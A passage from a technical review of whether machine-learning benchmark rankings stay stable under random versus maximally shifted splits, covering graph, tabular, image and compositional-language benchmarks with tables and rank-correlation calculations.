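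Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, compared three methods of dividing graph data into four folds: at random, with equal class proportions, and with an added balance in how often neighbours share a class. They tested seven architectures on 15 datasets, and on 8 of these the best architecture differed between the three methods. They conclude that how the folds are drawn can determine which architecture ranks first.

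Some of these wins were tiny. On PubMed, GPR-GNN beat H2GCN by 89.04% to 89.03% on random folds and lost by 88.92% to 89.03% on folds with equal class proportions. The standard deviation of accuracy between folds was 0.3 to 0.7 points. On Texas, a dataset of 183 web pages, the winner also changed and the margin was larger, but the standard deviation between folds was 8 to 15 points for the two leading architectures.

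Random folds alone can produce such changes. Jami and colleagues repeated the experiment with five folds instead of four, and the winner on random folds changed on at least CiteSeer, PubMed and Texas. Using five folds also gives the networks more training data, so this isn't a pure redraw. Still, it suggests that some of the eight changes would have happened between any two random draws.

Balancing the folds on neighbours' classes made scores steadier, with the smallest variation between folds, ranked across the seven architectures, on 13 of the 15 datasets. In nine combinations of architecture and dataset, the share of neighbours with the same class accounted for 2 to 29% of the variation in accuracy between random folds. Researchers can therefore control part of this variation, though most of it remained unexplained.

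### One dataset or 142

*Beyond IID* (June 2026) tested 11 models for tabular data, some tree-based and others pretrained networks, on 142 datasets. Small datasets get the most splits because their results vary most. Those with fewer than 500 training examples have 60 splits (three-fold cross-validation, repeated 20 times), those with 500 to 2,500 have 30, and most larger ones have 9. The splits are random unless a model's intended use calls for holding out later dates or whole groups, such as unseen hospitals.

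To measure how stable the ranking on a dataset is, *Beyond IID* ranks the methods on each split separately, computes Spearman's rho for every pair of splits, and takes the average. Call this average r. Averaging results over k splits gives a steadier ranking, and a standard formula, Spearman–Brown, estimates its reliability:

reliability = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

One can roughly think of this as the correlation to expect between two rankings that each average over k splits. Setting it to a target Φ and solving for k gives the number of splits a dataset needs:

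k = Φ(1 − r)/(r(1 − Φ)), rounded up

To reach a target of 0.8, a dataset needs one split if r = 0.9, four if r = 0.5, and 36 if r = 0.1. A low r can mean that the methods are nearly tied on that dataset, in which case many splits are needed to establish differences that hardly matter.

*Beyond IID* then checked how much the results changed with fewer splits. With a single split per dataset, the methods' overall win rates (the share of comparisons with other methods that they win) changed by well under 1 percentage point on average. *TabArena* (2025), an earlier benchmark of the same kind, had also found that one split per dataset gave similar overall results. Win rates on individual datasets became much less stable, varying by more than 20 points on several of them, which *Beyond IID* describes as close to random noise. Choosing the number of splits by the formula, with a target of 0.8, kept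 the average variation below 10 points on every dataset and used a fifth of the full compute.

The overall ranking is more stable than the ranking on a single dataset because luck in the split on one dataset has little to do with luck on another, so it mostly cancels out in the average. If the choice of split typically moves a method's win rate by 12 points on each dataset, it moves the average over 142 datasets by only about 1 point (12/√142).

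Averaging across datasets is useful for studying harder splits. If a shift favours one method, that method's advantage should appear on many datasets and remain in the average, while chance swaps in rank fade. But the average can also hide real effects if a shift helps a method on half the datasets and hurts it on the others.

Telling methods apart also requires enough datasets. *Beyond IID* compared 27 versions of its models in pairs. Of the 351 pairs, 75.5% differed significantly on the 103 datasets with random splits, but only 5.1% did on the 18 datasets with whole groups held out. The order of most methods on those 18 datasets is therefore uncertain, whatever the effect of holding out groups.

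For two of the grouped datasets, *Beyond IID* also ran six models on random splits and compared the rankings with those from the grouped splits. Tau was 0.60 for the molecule dataset and 0.49 for the dataset on algorithm running times. If there were no ties, 20% and about 26% of model pairs swapped order. But almost all the models had an error near zero on the random splits of the molecule data, so we can learn little from their order there, and the 0.60 may reflect broken ties more than a change in which model is better. To interpret either figure, we would need the tau between two sets of random splits of the same dataset.

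### The control for a harder split

A change in ranking under a harder split can be attributed to the shift only if it is larger than the changes between random splits. To test this, researchers can draw perhaps 20 random splits whose parts have the same sizes and class proportions as those of the harder split, then tune and train every method in the same way on every split, with the same number of training runs. The tau between the harder split's ranking and the random splits' rankings should be clearly lower than the typical tau between the rankings on two random splits.

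Moreno-Torres and colleagues compared their shifted folds with ordinary ones. Significant differences between classifiers recurred 38.9% of the time on ordinary folds and 1.0% of the time on shifted folds, so the effect of the shift is the drop from 38.9% to 1.0%, not from 100%.

*STRABLE* applies the same rule to types of data instead of splits. It compares the ranking of methods on each of eight fields, such as education or food, with the ranking on all 108 tables. For each field, it also draws 200 random sets with the same number of tables and computes the tau between each set's ranking and the full ranking. Education's tau of 0.54 was low, but only borderline compared with random sets of its size. Food, with six tables and a tau of 0.27, was the only field clearly below its random range.

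Tau alone isn't enough, since both new splits in the five-method example had a tau of 0.4. It is better to also check, for each pair of methods, whether their gap on the harder split lies outside the range of gaps on the random splits. With 20 random splits, if the harder split were just another random draw, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of giving the gap most favourable to the weaker method. Ten methods make 45 pairs, so about two would pass this test by luck. The threshold therefore needs to be stricter when there are many pairs.

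A check that takes less compute is to resample the test examples without retraining anything. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a benchmark of 899 questions for language models, repeatedly drew half of its questions. The ranking of the top ten models had an average tau of 0.89 with the ranking on all 899, and gaps below about 2 points were indistinguishable from chance. These figures make the ranking look somewhat more stable than it is, because each half is part of the full set it is compared with. *BenchBrowser* (2026) also compares two samples drawn independently, which is closer to comparing two splits.

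A ranking can change a lot when only the test examples are resampled. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tested 96 configurations of models that detect depression in recorded interviews. The configuration that did best in cross-validation came 20th on the official test set, and tau between the two rankings was 0.49. The official split contains some shift, but the disagreement may also reflect which examples ended up in the test set. When those examples were resampled, the official winner came first in only 32% of the samples, and its rank ranged from about 1st to 19th. The audit therefore warns against taking small differences in rank on this split literally. Resampling the test set doesn't capture variation from the choice of training data, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

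Random splits can also understate the noise on a harder split. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that average scores took longer to settle on shifted folds than on ordinary ones. And if a test is so hard that every method scores close to guessing, the gaps between scores shrink and the order depends more on chance. A ranking on such a split could differ from all the random ones just because it is noisier. Researchers can check for this by computing several maximally shifted splits from different starting points. If the shift changes which methods do best, the rankings on those splits should agree with one another better than with the rankings on random splits.

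## Do rankings hold when image benchmarks are re-split for maximum shift?

Some rankings of image methods barely change under a much harder split, while others change substantially. Most of the studies that test this are from 2021 and 2022, so their models are old, but two are from 2026. None of the studies that re-split a dataset ran the full control of about 20 random splits of the same sizes. We therefore have to use other signs, such as a steady trend or agreement between tasks, to judge whether a change in order is more than chance.

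### Moving whole classes

In 2021, Milbich and colleagues studied deep metric learning, which trains a network to give images of the same class similar features and tests it on classes it has never seen. Because the training and test sets share no classes, the class-count constraint can't apply, and the algorithm moves whole classes instead of single images.

The image benchmarks are CUB200-2011 (11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird), CARS196 (16,185 photographs of 196 car models) and Stanford Online Products (120,053 photographs of 22,634 products). The standard splits for birds and cars are arbitrary because they assign classes alphabetically, the first half to training and the second half to testing.

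Starting from the standard split, the algorithm gives each training class C the score

‖μ_C − μ_train‖ − ‖μ_C − μ_test‖

where μ_C is the average feature vector of the class, and the other two averages cover the whole training and test parts. A high score means that the class lies far from its own part and close to the other one. The algorithm scores the test classes in the same way with the roles reversed, exchanges the highest-scoring classes, and repeats this until the distance between the parts stops rising. To save time, it uses only the averages in the Fréchet distance and ignores the covariances.

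Suppose the class averages are 0, 1 and 8 in the training part and 2, 9 and 10 in the test part. The overall averages are 3 and 7. The training class at 8 and the test class at 2 have the highest scores, and swapping them gives {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10}, with averages of 1 and 9. No further swap widens the gap between the averages, so the algorithm starts removing classes. It drops the training class closest to the test average and the test class closest to the training average. This leaves {0, 1} and {9, 10}, and the gap grows from 8 to 9.

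Milbich and colleagues allowed up to half the data to be removed. The hardest splits may therefore also have less training data, and some methods may cope with that better than others. This makes it harder to attribute a change in ranking on those splits to the shift alone.

They selected eight splits for cars, with Fréchet distances from 8.6 to 123.0, eight for products, from 3.4 to 235.1, and nine for birds, from 19.2 to 173.9. Two of the bird splits are easier than the standard split because the swaps ran in reverse. Other pretrained networks gave a similar progression of distances, so the splits don't depend much on the network that supplied the features.

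### Birds and cars against products

Milbich and colleagues trained eight methods five times each on every split. The table shows results for six of them on the standard split and the hardest split. Scores are mean average precision, in per cent, calculated over the 1,000 images nearest to each test image. The score is higher when images of the same class as the test image are ranked first.

| Method | Birds, standard | Birds, hardest | Cars, standard | Cars, hardest | Products, standard | Products, hardest |
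|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2SD | 36.49 | 28.83 | 37.41 | 21.02 | 48.25 | 36.98 |
| Uniform Prior | 36.07 | 27.73 | 34.03 | 17.80 | 47.49 | 36.37 |
| ProxyAnchor | 35.23 | 28.18 | 35.83 | 17.16 | 47.57 | 34.65 |
| ArcFace | 34.39 | 26.90 | 33.93 | 15.40 | 47.76 | 34.68 |
| R-Margin | 34.28 | 26.64 | 34.34 | 18.68 | 47.94 | 37.08 |
| Multisimilarity | 33.79 | 25.29 | 34.01 | 17.38 | 47.23 | 36.76 |

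Multisimilarity compares images with each other, while ArcFace and ProxyAnchor compare each image with a learned reference point, or proxy, for its class. R-Margin encourages more varied features, Uniform Prior adds an adversarial penalty, and S2SD trains the network partly on its own outputs.

Milbich and colleagues found that the ranking of methods was largely stable on birds and cars. On products, ArcFace and ProxyAnchor fell behind the rest as the shift grew. The paper doesn't report rank correlations, but a new calculation from the scores above gives a Kendall's tau between the standard and hardest splits of 0.87 for birds, 0.60 for cars and 0.20 for products. The ranking on cars changes only because ProxyAnchor drops from second to fifth, so the weakness of proxy-based methods isn't entirely confined to products.

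The change on products is unlikely to be noise from training. On another measure, recall at 1 (the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class), ArcFace led Multisimilarity by 0.30 points on the standard split. On the next five splits, the difference was +0.06, +0.08, −0.43, −0.75 and −0.85 points. The standard deviation between runs was around 0.1 or lower. But each level of shift has only one split, and successive splits share most of their classes, so the trend could still reflect something about those particular products.

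The gaps between methods also widened. From the standard split to the hardest, the range of the six scores grew from 1.0 to 2.4 points on products and from 3.5 to 5.6 on cars. A harder split can separate methods that are nearly tied on an easy one.

### One score for all levels of shift

To compare methods across all the splits, Milbich and colleagues rescale the Fréchet distances so that the easiest split is at 0 and the hardest at 1, and plot recall against distance. The area under this curve is the aggregated generalisation score:

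score = Σ (sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ) × (Rᵢ + Rᵢ₊₁)/2

where sᵢ is the rescaled distance of split i and Rᵢ is the method's recall on it. This is an average in which a split counts for more if its neighbours are far away. On cars, S2SD's recall fell from 87.9% on the standard split to 72.6% on the hardest, and its score is 80.2.

| Method | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2SD | 67.7 | 80.2 | 75.1 |
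| DiVA | 66.4 | 78.6 | 75.0 |
| Uniform Prior | 65.7 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| R-Margin | 65.4 | 77.3 | 74.9 |
| ProxyAnchor | 65.1 | 76.6 | 74.0 |
| Multisimilarity | 64.3 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Margin | 63.6 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| ArcFace | 63.3 | 73.2 | 73.9 |

S2SD comes first on all three datasets, followed by DiVA, which adds self-supervised tasks to training. ArcFace comes last each time. These averages are more informative than a result on one arbitrary split, but they can hide changes in ranking as the shift grows. If one method's recall falls in a straight line from 80% to 60% and another's from 76% to 64%, both average 70%, although the first is better under small shifts and the second under large ones. The average also depends on how large the shifts in the chosen splits are, because adding harder splits would favour the second method.

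Milbich and colleagues also varied the network. Larger versions of the same architecture improved performance only up to a point, and they lost about as much performance as smaller ones as the shift grew. The choice of pretrained network mattered more. BiT, a network trained on 14 million general images, beat the specially trained methods on birds without any training on birds, but trailed them on cars and products. CLIP, trained on images with captions, came close to the specially trained methods on cars only when the shift was large.

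On the bird and car benchmarks, giving each network two or five labelled images of every test class helped more on the harder splits, and it helped weaker methods such as ArcFace more than S2SD or DiVA. A ranking under large shift may therefore not apply to someone who can label a few images of each new class.

### Twenty entries on random and shifted splits

Pintelas and Livieris (2026) found much larger changes in ranking. They compared 20 entries on four two-class tasks: detecting malignant skin lesions, deepfake faces, plant disease and pneumonia. All the entries are built from the same small network, MobileNetV3-Small, and most are ensembles, which combine several trained networks. They scored each entry once on a random split and once on a split that maximises the JSD within each class. Both splits used 30% of the data for training and validation and 70% for testing. The score is the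 geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes.

Pintelas and Livieris published the scores but no rank correlations, so the values of Spearman's rho below are newly calculated from their scores, with tied entries sharing the average of their ranks. Two of the entries trained for only one pass through the data and came last on every random split, so the table also gives rho without them.

| Task | JSD of the shifted split | Rho, all 20 entries | Rho, 18 entries | Scores of the 18 on the random split |
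|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.360 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.791 to 0.831 |
| Deepfakes | 0.545 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.706 to 0.793 |
| Plant disease | 0.434 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.942 to 0.972 |
| Pneumonia | 0.142 | 0.25 | −0.03 | 0.914 to 0.963 |

For skin lesions, an entry's rank on the random split does not predict its rank on the shifted one. An ensemble of three networks, chosen from 500 by validation score, came second on the random split (0.825) and eighteenth on the shifted split (0.597). RSEN, which trains a network to agree with a running average of its own earlier versions, rose from sixteenth to first.

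Many entries were nearly tied before re-splitting. On the random pneumonia split, twelve of them scored between 0.950 and 0.963, and the results table gives no spread over repeated runs. Part of the original order is therefore probably due to chance, and we would expect a low rho if the order after re-splitting were due to chance too.

The ranking on shifted splits doesn't seem to be due to chance, though. If it were, the rankings on the four shifted splits would be largely unrelated. A further calculation from the same scores gives an average rho of 0.83 between two different tasks' rankings on shifted splits, compared with 0.53 on random splits. The same entries tend to do well on shifted splits across tasks as different as skin and leaf images.

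Five of the losing entries train a pool of 50 or 500 networks and select one or more by validation score. These five ranked last on the shifted splits for skin lesions, deepfakes and plant disease. The validation images came from the training part, so a high validation score showed only that a network did well on images like those it was trained on. On the random split, the test images were also like the training images, and selecting by validation score did no harm.

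These five entries are variants of two simple procedures, so they amount to much less than five independent observations. Two more entries are versions of GeNeX, the method Pintelas and Livieris propose, and another four are versions of HeX, from their earlier work. Counting variants separately gives a procedure with several variants more weight in the correlation.

Pintelas and Livieris also have a conflict of roles, because they built both the split and the winning method, GeNeX. The split makes validation scores misleading, and GeNeX trains its networks without using them. A version of GeNeX came first on three of the four shifted splits, but neither version ranked higher than third on any random split. On the fourth task, skin lesions, RSEN scored 0.721 and the better GeNeX version 0.718, although the paper describes GeNeX as ahead of all the baselines. HWA, an older method that averages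 the weights of several networks, was within 0.012 of GeNeX on each of the other three tasks. The evidence that selecting by validation score fails under this kind of shift is therefore much stronger than the evidence that GeNeX is the best alternative.

The order at the bottom of the deepfake ranking means little, because four entries scored below 0.5, the most random guessing can achieve on this measure. A model that ignored the image and answered "fake" 80% of the time would score 0.40, about the same as the two lowest entries.

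The pneumonia task uses the children's chest X-rays from the file-property experiment. The published test set seems about as hard as the maximally shifted one. Vangala and colleagues fully fine-tuned eight pretrained networks and tested them on the published split. Their average results for the two classes convert to geometric means of 0.74 to 0.81. On the shifted split of Pintelas and Livieris, the two single networks chosen by validation score got 0.80 and 0.81, despite having far less training data. Pintelas and Livieris's random split is the unusual one for this dataset, with scores of 0.91 and 0.93.

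Vangala and colleagues also showed that near-tied networks easily change order on these images, even when the split stays the same. Their eight networks differed by at most 0.026 in AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Freezing most of each network instead of fine-tuning all of it changed AUROC by 0.044 on average and changed the networks' order.

### Harder class divisions in few-shot learning

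In few-shot learning, as in metric learning, the test classes do not appear in training. The model gets one or a few labelled images of each test class and must then recognise other images of those classes. Arnold and Sha (2021), in *Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning*, asked whether the best method depends on how far the test classes are from the training classes.

Their algorithm aims for a chosen distance instead of the largest possible one. It averages the features of each class, places one centre for the training classes and another for the test classes, and minimises a clustering loss plus the penalty

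λ(D − R)²

where D measures the divergence between the two groups and R is the level the user wants. The top 60% of classes on the resulting scale go to training, and the rest alternate between validation and testing. Arnold and Sha call a division with R = 0.04 easy and one with R = 0.96 hard.

They compared four methods. MAML, the main gradient-based method, adjusts the whole network to each new task with a few training steps. ANIL adjusts only the last layer. ProtoNet, a metric-based method, leaves the network unchanged and assigns each image to the class whose average features are nearest. Multiclass trains an ordinary classifier, then uses its features the way ProtoNet does. At the time, several studies had suggested that good fixed features were enough.

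Arnold and Sha conclude that gradient-based methods can overtake metric-based ones when the classes are hardest to transfer to. The clearest case is mini-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, with five labelled images per class. Multiclass beat MAML by 70.27% to 67.92% on the easy division and lost by 61.86% to 62.25% on the hard one. But MAML already led narrowly on the random division, so the winner did not change between the random and hard divisions.

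The table gives MAML's lead over the best of the other three methods, in percentage points, calculated from their results on mini-ImageNet and CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

| Dataset and labelled images per class | Random division | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, one | 4.27 | 1.43 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR100, five | 2.04 | 1.22 | 2.71 |
| mini-ImageNet, one | 1.24 | 1.22 | 0.25 |
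| mini-ImageNet, five | 0.22 | −2.35 | 0.39 |

With five labelled images, MAML's lead was larger on the hard division than on the easy one, but with one labelled image it shrank to almost nothing. MAML's advantage under large shift therefore depends on how much labelled data there is, which would make sense if adjusting a whole network needs more than one example per class.

FC100, a division of CIFAR100 made by people, keeps related classes, such as different kinds of tree, in the same part. With five labelled images, MAML scored 51.48% on FC100, lower than on the hard division, and led by only 0.26 points. So MAML doesn't necessarily have a larger lead on a division where it scores lower.

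The slopes are steadier evidence than the leads. Arnold and Sha fitted a line to each method's accuracy as R rose from 0.04 to 0.96, and MAML's accuracy fell most slowly on all four datasets. On CIFAR100, it fell by 11.53 points per unit of divergence, compared with 14.88 for ProtoNet and about 12.4 for the other two methods.

Arnold and Sha also tested a version of Multiclass that adjusts the whole network with five training steps on each new task. On the hard division of CIFAR100, this raised accuracy from 53.02% to 70.98%, far above MAML's 55.73%. It also beat the fixed-feature methods on the hard divisions of mini-ImageNet, a larger subset of ImageNet and a set of handwritten characters, but on faces it scored 83.35%, below ProtoNet's 85.48%. They report this version only on the hard divisions. It may also have led on the easy ones, in which case the shift didn't change its rank.

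### ERM loses a narrow lead

The studies so far compare ways of learning features or combining networks. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) instead compares ERM with methods designed for distribution shift. It sorts photographs by class and context, such as "cat with sink" or "dog with surfboard", and links contexts that often occur in the same photographs. The distance d between two contexts is based on their positions in this network of links, so it measures how contexts co-occur, not how the images look.

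In one task, a model learns to tell cats from dogs. The training cats are always on sofas and beds, and the test images always show dogs with shelves. Only the training dogs change, from dogs with cabinets and beds (d = 0.44) to dogs with boats and surfboards (d = 1.43). The training set always has 400 images. Three other tasks use the same design.

The table shows accuracy at the smallest and largest distances. CDANN is a variant of DANN that takes the class into account when it makes domains hard to tell apart, and IRM is invariant risk minimisation.

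| Task and distance | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL | CDANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog, smallest | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.837 | 0.798 | 0.729 |
| Cat or dog, largest | 0.240 | 0.341 | 0.264 | 0.302 | 0.326 |
| Bus or truck, smallest | 0.950 | 0.863 | 0.901 | 0.925 | 0.944 |
| Bus or truck, largest | 0.609 | 0.634 | 0.665 | 0.640 | 0.584 |
| Elephant or horse, smallest | 0.964 | 0.943 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 0.921 |
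| Elephant or horse, largest | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.779 |
| Bowl or cup, smallest | 0.888 | 0.883 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.879 |
| Bowl or cup, largest | 0.276 | 0.404 | 0.303 | 0.274 | 0.280 |

ERM came first in all four tasks at the smallest distance, but fourth or fifth at the largest. At the largest distance, IRM came first in two tasks, and group DRO and CDANN came first in one each.

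The test sets are small, with 129 to 375 images, and the results have no error margins. At the smallest distance, ERM led by one correctly classified image for dogs, one for trucks, three for horses and two for cups. At the largest distance, it trailed the winner by 13 images for dogs, 9 for trucks, 7 for horses and 48 for cups. The evidence that ERM falls behind under large shift is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads under small shift, although one of five equally good methods would be unlikely to win all four tasks by luck.

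A more serious problem is that each test set contains only one of the two classes, so a model that always answered "dog" would get 100% on the first task. A plausible explanation for the low scores at large distances is that the model has seen cats indoors and dogs on the water, so it mistakes a dog near a shelf for a cat. But a method could score better either by relying less on the background or by answering "dog" more often, and these results can't distinguish the two.

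Liang and Zou repeated the first task with eight more animals, which makes it less likely that a general preference for "dog" explains the scores. ERM led by 0.762 to 0.699 at the smallest distance, a gap of eight images. At the largest distance, CDANN led ERM by 0.304 to 0.265, but ERM came third rather than last. The broad pattern held, but the reversal was weaker.

*HSFM* (2026) tests a newer training method on a version of the task whose test set has 201 cats and 259 dogs, all with shelves. This avoids the single-class problem, but the paper uses only one set of training contexts, so it can't show whether the ranking changes with distance. The validation images, like the test images, show animals with shelves, which makes the test less strict.

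In a separate experiment by Liang and Zou, the best method depended on the metric, even with the split fixed. The training and test sets contained the same contexts in different proportions. Most training cats were indoors and most training dogs outdoors, while the test set was balanced. With 12% of the training images in the rarer combinations of animal and setting, ERM had the highest average accuracy, 0.840, but CDANN had the highest accuracy on each method's worst combination, 0.750 compared with 0.715 for ERM.

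### Harder backgrounds without a clear reversal

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, November 2026) includes the random control that the other studies lack. Li cut eight kinds of object out of photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of new background, with a different kind of background for each kind of object. There are 40,320 such pairings. Each pairing uses every kind of object and every kind of background equally often, much as a class-count constraint would require.

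Li divided 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves of similar strength, used the first half to find the hardest pairing of objects with backgrounds, and tested classifiers from the second half on it. Li split them so that the test wouldn't be built from the weaknesses of the models it compared. The hardest pairing included aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Accuracy barely changed for 14 classifiers when Li pasted objects back onto their own backgrounds. On new photographs, those 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy over 200 random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one.

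Some classifiers swapped places, but there was no clear reversal. In 79 pairs of classifiers, one reliably led the other over all combinations of object and background. A reversal required the leader to fall behind by more than 2 points on the hardest combination, even after allowing for uncertainty about the photographs. This did not happen in any of the 79 pairs.

Li changed only the test images and didn't retrain any models, so this experiment can't show what happens when the training images shift too. Most of the drop also came from only two kinds of image, aeroplanes and trucks.

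### Why some rankings hold and others don't

Two methods swap places only if the leader loses more points than its rival on the harder split, by a margin larger than its lead on the easy split. On products, ArcFace led Multisimilarity by 0.53 points of average precision on the standard split, but moving to the hardest split lowered its score by 2.61 points more than Multisimilarity's, so it fell behind. On cars, S2SD led ArcFace by 3.48 points and then lost less than ArcFace did, so its lead grew.

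Near-ties are therefore the first thing to look for. Among the datasets of Milbich and colleagues, the products dataset had the closest scores on the standard split and the most swaps in rank. In Pintelas and Livieris's tests, deepfake detection had the widest spread of scores on the random splits and by far the most stable order. Li's classifiers had published ImageNet accuracies ranging from 63.1% to 88.9%, and the driving models that kept their order under shift were also mostly far apart. Spread isn't the whole explanation, however, because methods changed order more on cars than on birds, even though their scores were more spread out on cars.

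The other factor is whether the shift disrupts something only some methods rely on, such as validation scores in the ensemble experiment or fixed features in few-shot learning. When all methods rely on much the same thing, as classifiers trained on ImageNet probably do, a harder test tends to lower their scores together.

The size of the shift alone is a poor predictor of whether a ranking will hold. Of Pintelas and Livieris's four tasks, deepfakes had the largest JSD and the most stable ranking, while pneumonia had the smallest JSD and its ranking was barely preserved. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a ranking can hold under a large shift and change under a modest one.

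## Do rankings hold when language tests hold out new combinations?

Some language tests hold out new combinations of familiar words. On some datasets, methods rank almost the same on such a test as they do on an ordinary split, while on others the ranking doesn't carry over at all.

These tests measure compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. Someone who knows "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" can follow "jump twice" the first time they hear it. The model usually has to turn a sentence into a formal output, such as a list of actions or a database query. These outputs don't fall into a few classes, so there are no class counts to hold fixed, and the split needs another constraint.

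### Same parts, different combinations

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum compound divergence (MCD) split. Its dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films, each with a matching database query. A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each one. The paper calls single rules atoms and groups of linked rules compounds. In an MCD split, the training and test sets have nearly the same atoms but very different compounds.

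Both comparisons use the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ and qₖ are the shares of item k in the training and test parts. The coefficient C_α is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if no item occurs in both parts. The atom divergence is 1 − C_α over atoms with α = 0.5, and the compound divergence is 1 − C_α over compounds with α = 0.1. Keysers and colleagues give less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside a larger one, so that the same combination doesn't count twice.

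With α = 0.1, a compound that occurs in training adds little to the divergence, even if it is rare there. Suppose one compound makes up 90% of the training part and 10% of the test part, and a second makes up the rest of each. The compound divergence is 0.15, whereas α = 0.5 would give 0.40.

The algorithm starts with two empty parts and adds one question at a time, choosing the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes a question to avoid getting stuck. It makes some choices at random, so different runs produce different splits.

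A dataset of four questions shows the steps: "Who directed M0?", "Who produced M0?", "Did M1 direct M0?" and "Did M1 produce M0?", where M0 and M1 stand for names. Suppose the algorithm first puts "Who directed M0?" into training and "Who produced M0?" into the test part. Adding "Did M1 direct M0?" to training would leave training without the verb "produce", so the algorithm adds "Did M1 produce M0?" instead and puts "Did M1 direct M0?" into the test part. Each question form and each verb now occurs in half of the questions in each part, so the atom divergence is 0. No pairing of form and verb occurs in both parts, so the compound divergence is 1. This is the same arrangement as in the example of the black and white cats and dogs.

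Holding atoms fixed serves much the same purpose as the class-count constraint. Otherwise, the most shifted split might put every question about directing in the test set, and a model would fail simply because the verb never appeared in its training data.

Even with both constraints, the training and test sets can differ in other ways, such as query length. In the three MCD splits of CFQ, training queries are on average only 73 to 84% as long as test queries.

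### How far accuracy fell

The three splits have compound divergences of 0.69 to 0.71 and atom divergences of 0.02. A random split scores 0 on both, and a split that holds out long queries has a compound divergence of only 0.18. Keysers and colleagues trained three networks on about 96,000 questions per split. They did the same with SCAN, a synthetic dataset from 2018 that pairs commands such as "jump twice" with sequences of actions. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were exactly right.

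| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

They also built splits at intermediate levels of compound divergence, in steps of 0.1. As divergence rose, accuracy fell steadily on CFQ, while on SCAN it stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2 and then dropped. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, compared with 11 to 22% for differences in length. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that a follow-up by Furrer and colleagues found the same negative relationship between divergence and accuracy for networks designed to generalise compositionally, and that pretraining did not remove it.

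Compound divergence alone doesn't determine how hard a split is. The three networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first MCD split of CFQ. The averages in the table imply that they averaged below 14% on the other two, even though all three splits have almost the same divergence.

The ranking of the networks is hard to judge from these results because all three nearly tied on the random splits. They also failed in similar ways, with 68% of the errors on the first MCD split occurring on the same questions. But the ranking on MCD splits differed between datasets, as the LSTM came last on CFQ and first on SCAN.

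### When more divergence goes with higher accuracy

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found the opposite relationship in variants of SCAN. In one test, a small Transformer saw the verb "jump" in training only as a command on its own, then had to handle it in longer commands. They added up to 90 invented verbs to the training data while keeping its size about the same. The model almost always failed without these verbs but was usually right with 90 of them. Compound divergence rose with accuracy (rank correlation 0.99 over 24 datasets).

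The formula allows this. Suppose the training and test sets contain the same combinations in the same proportions. Replacing half of the training data with combinations that never occur in the test set halves every shared pₖ, so the coefficient falls to 0.5^0.1 = 0.93 and the divergence rises from 0 to 0.07, even though the model has seen every combination in the test set.

Moisio and colleagues say their result contradicts the earlier one. But adding verbs also raised the atom divergence, which Keysers and colleagues had kept at 0.02 or less. The two findings are compatible if compound divergence predicts difficulty only among splits of the same dataset that keep atom divergence low. Comparing compound divergence between datasets would then be a mistake.

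A newer design varies the two kinds of difference separately. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) groups equivalent sequences of operations and first puts each group entirely in training or entirely in test. It then swaps members between the two to raise the overlap step by step. A separate setting controls how much the frequencies of single operations differ between training and test.

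### A grammar, a pretrained model and a hybrid

Questions written by people don't come with a record of the rules behind them. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) therefore defined atoms and compounds from the target query alone. In a geography query, for instance, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. Their algorithm for making a target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) split starts from a random split, swaps examples until every atom occurs in training, and then makes swaps that raise the compound divergence until it finds no more.

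The three systems compared were NQG, T5 and a hybrid of the two, NQG-T5. NQG is a grammar-based parser that looks for a small set of rules to explain the training data, such as a rule that turns "X after Y" into the actions for Y followed by those for X. It gives no answer when its rules don't fit a sentence. T5 is a pretrained model, here with 220 million parameters. NQG-T5 uses NQG's answer if there is one and T5's otherwise.

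GeoQuery contains 880 questions about US geography. SPIDER is the collection of database questions that Godbole and Jia re-split by likelihood. In a template split, queries with the same pattern all go into the same part.

| Split | Grammar | T5 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, long outputs held out | 100 | 14.4 | 100 |
| SCAN, MCD | 100 | 15.4 | 100 |
| GeoQuery, standard | 76.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
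| GeoQuery, template | 61.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| GeoQuery, length | 37.4 | 39.1 | 52.2 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 41.1 | 54.3 | 56.6 |
| SPIDER, random | 1.3 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| SPIDER, template | 0.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| SPIDER, length | 0.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| SPIDER, TMCD | 0.5 | 60.9 | 60.8 |

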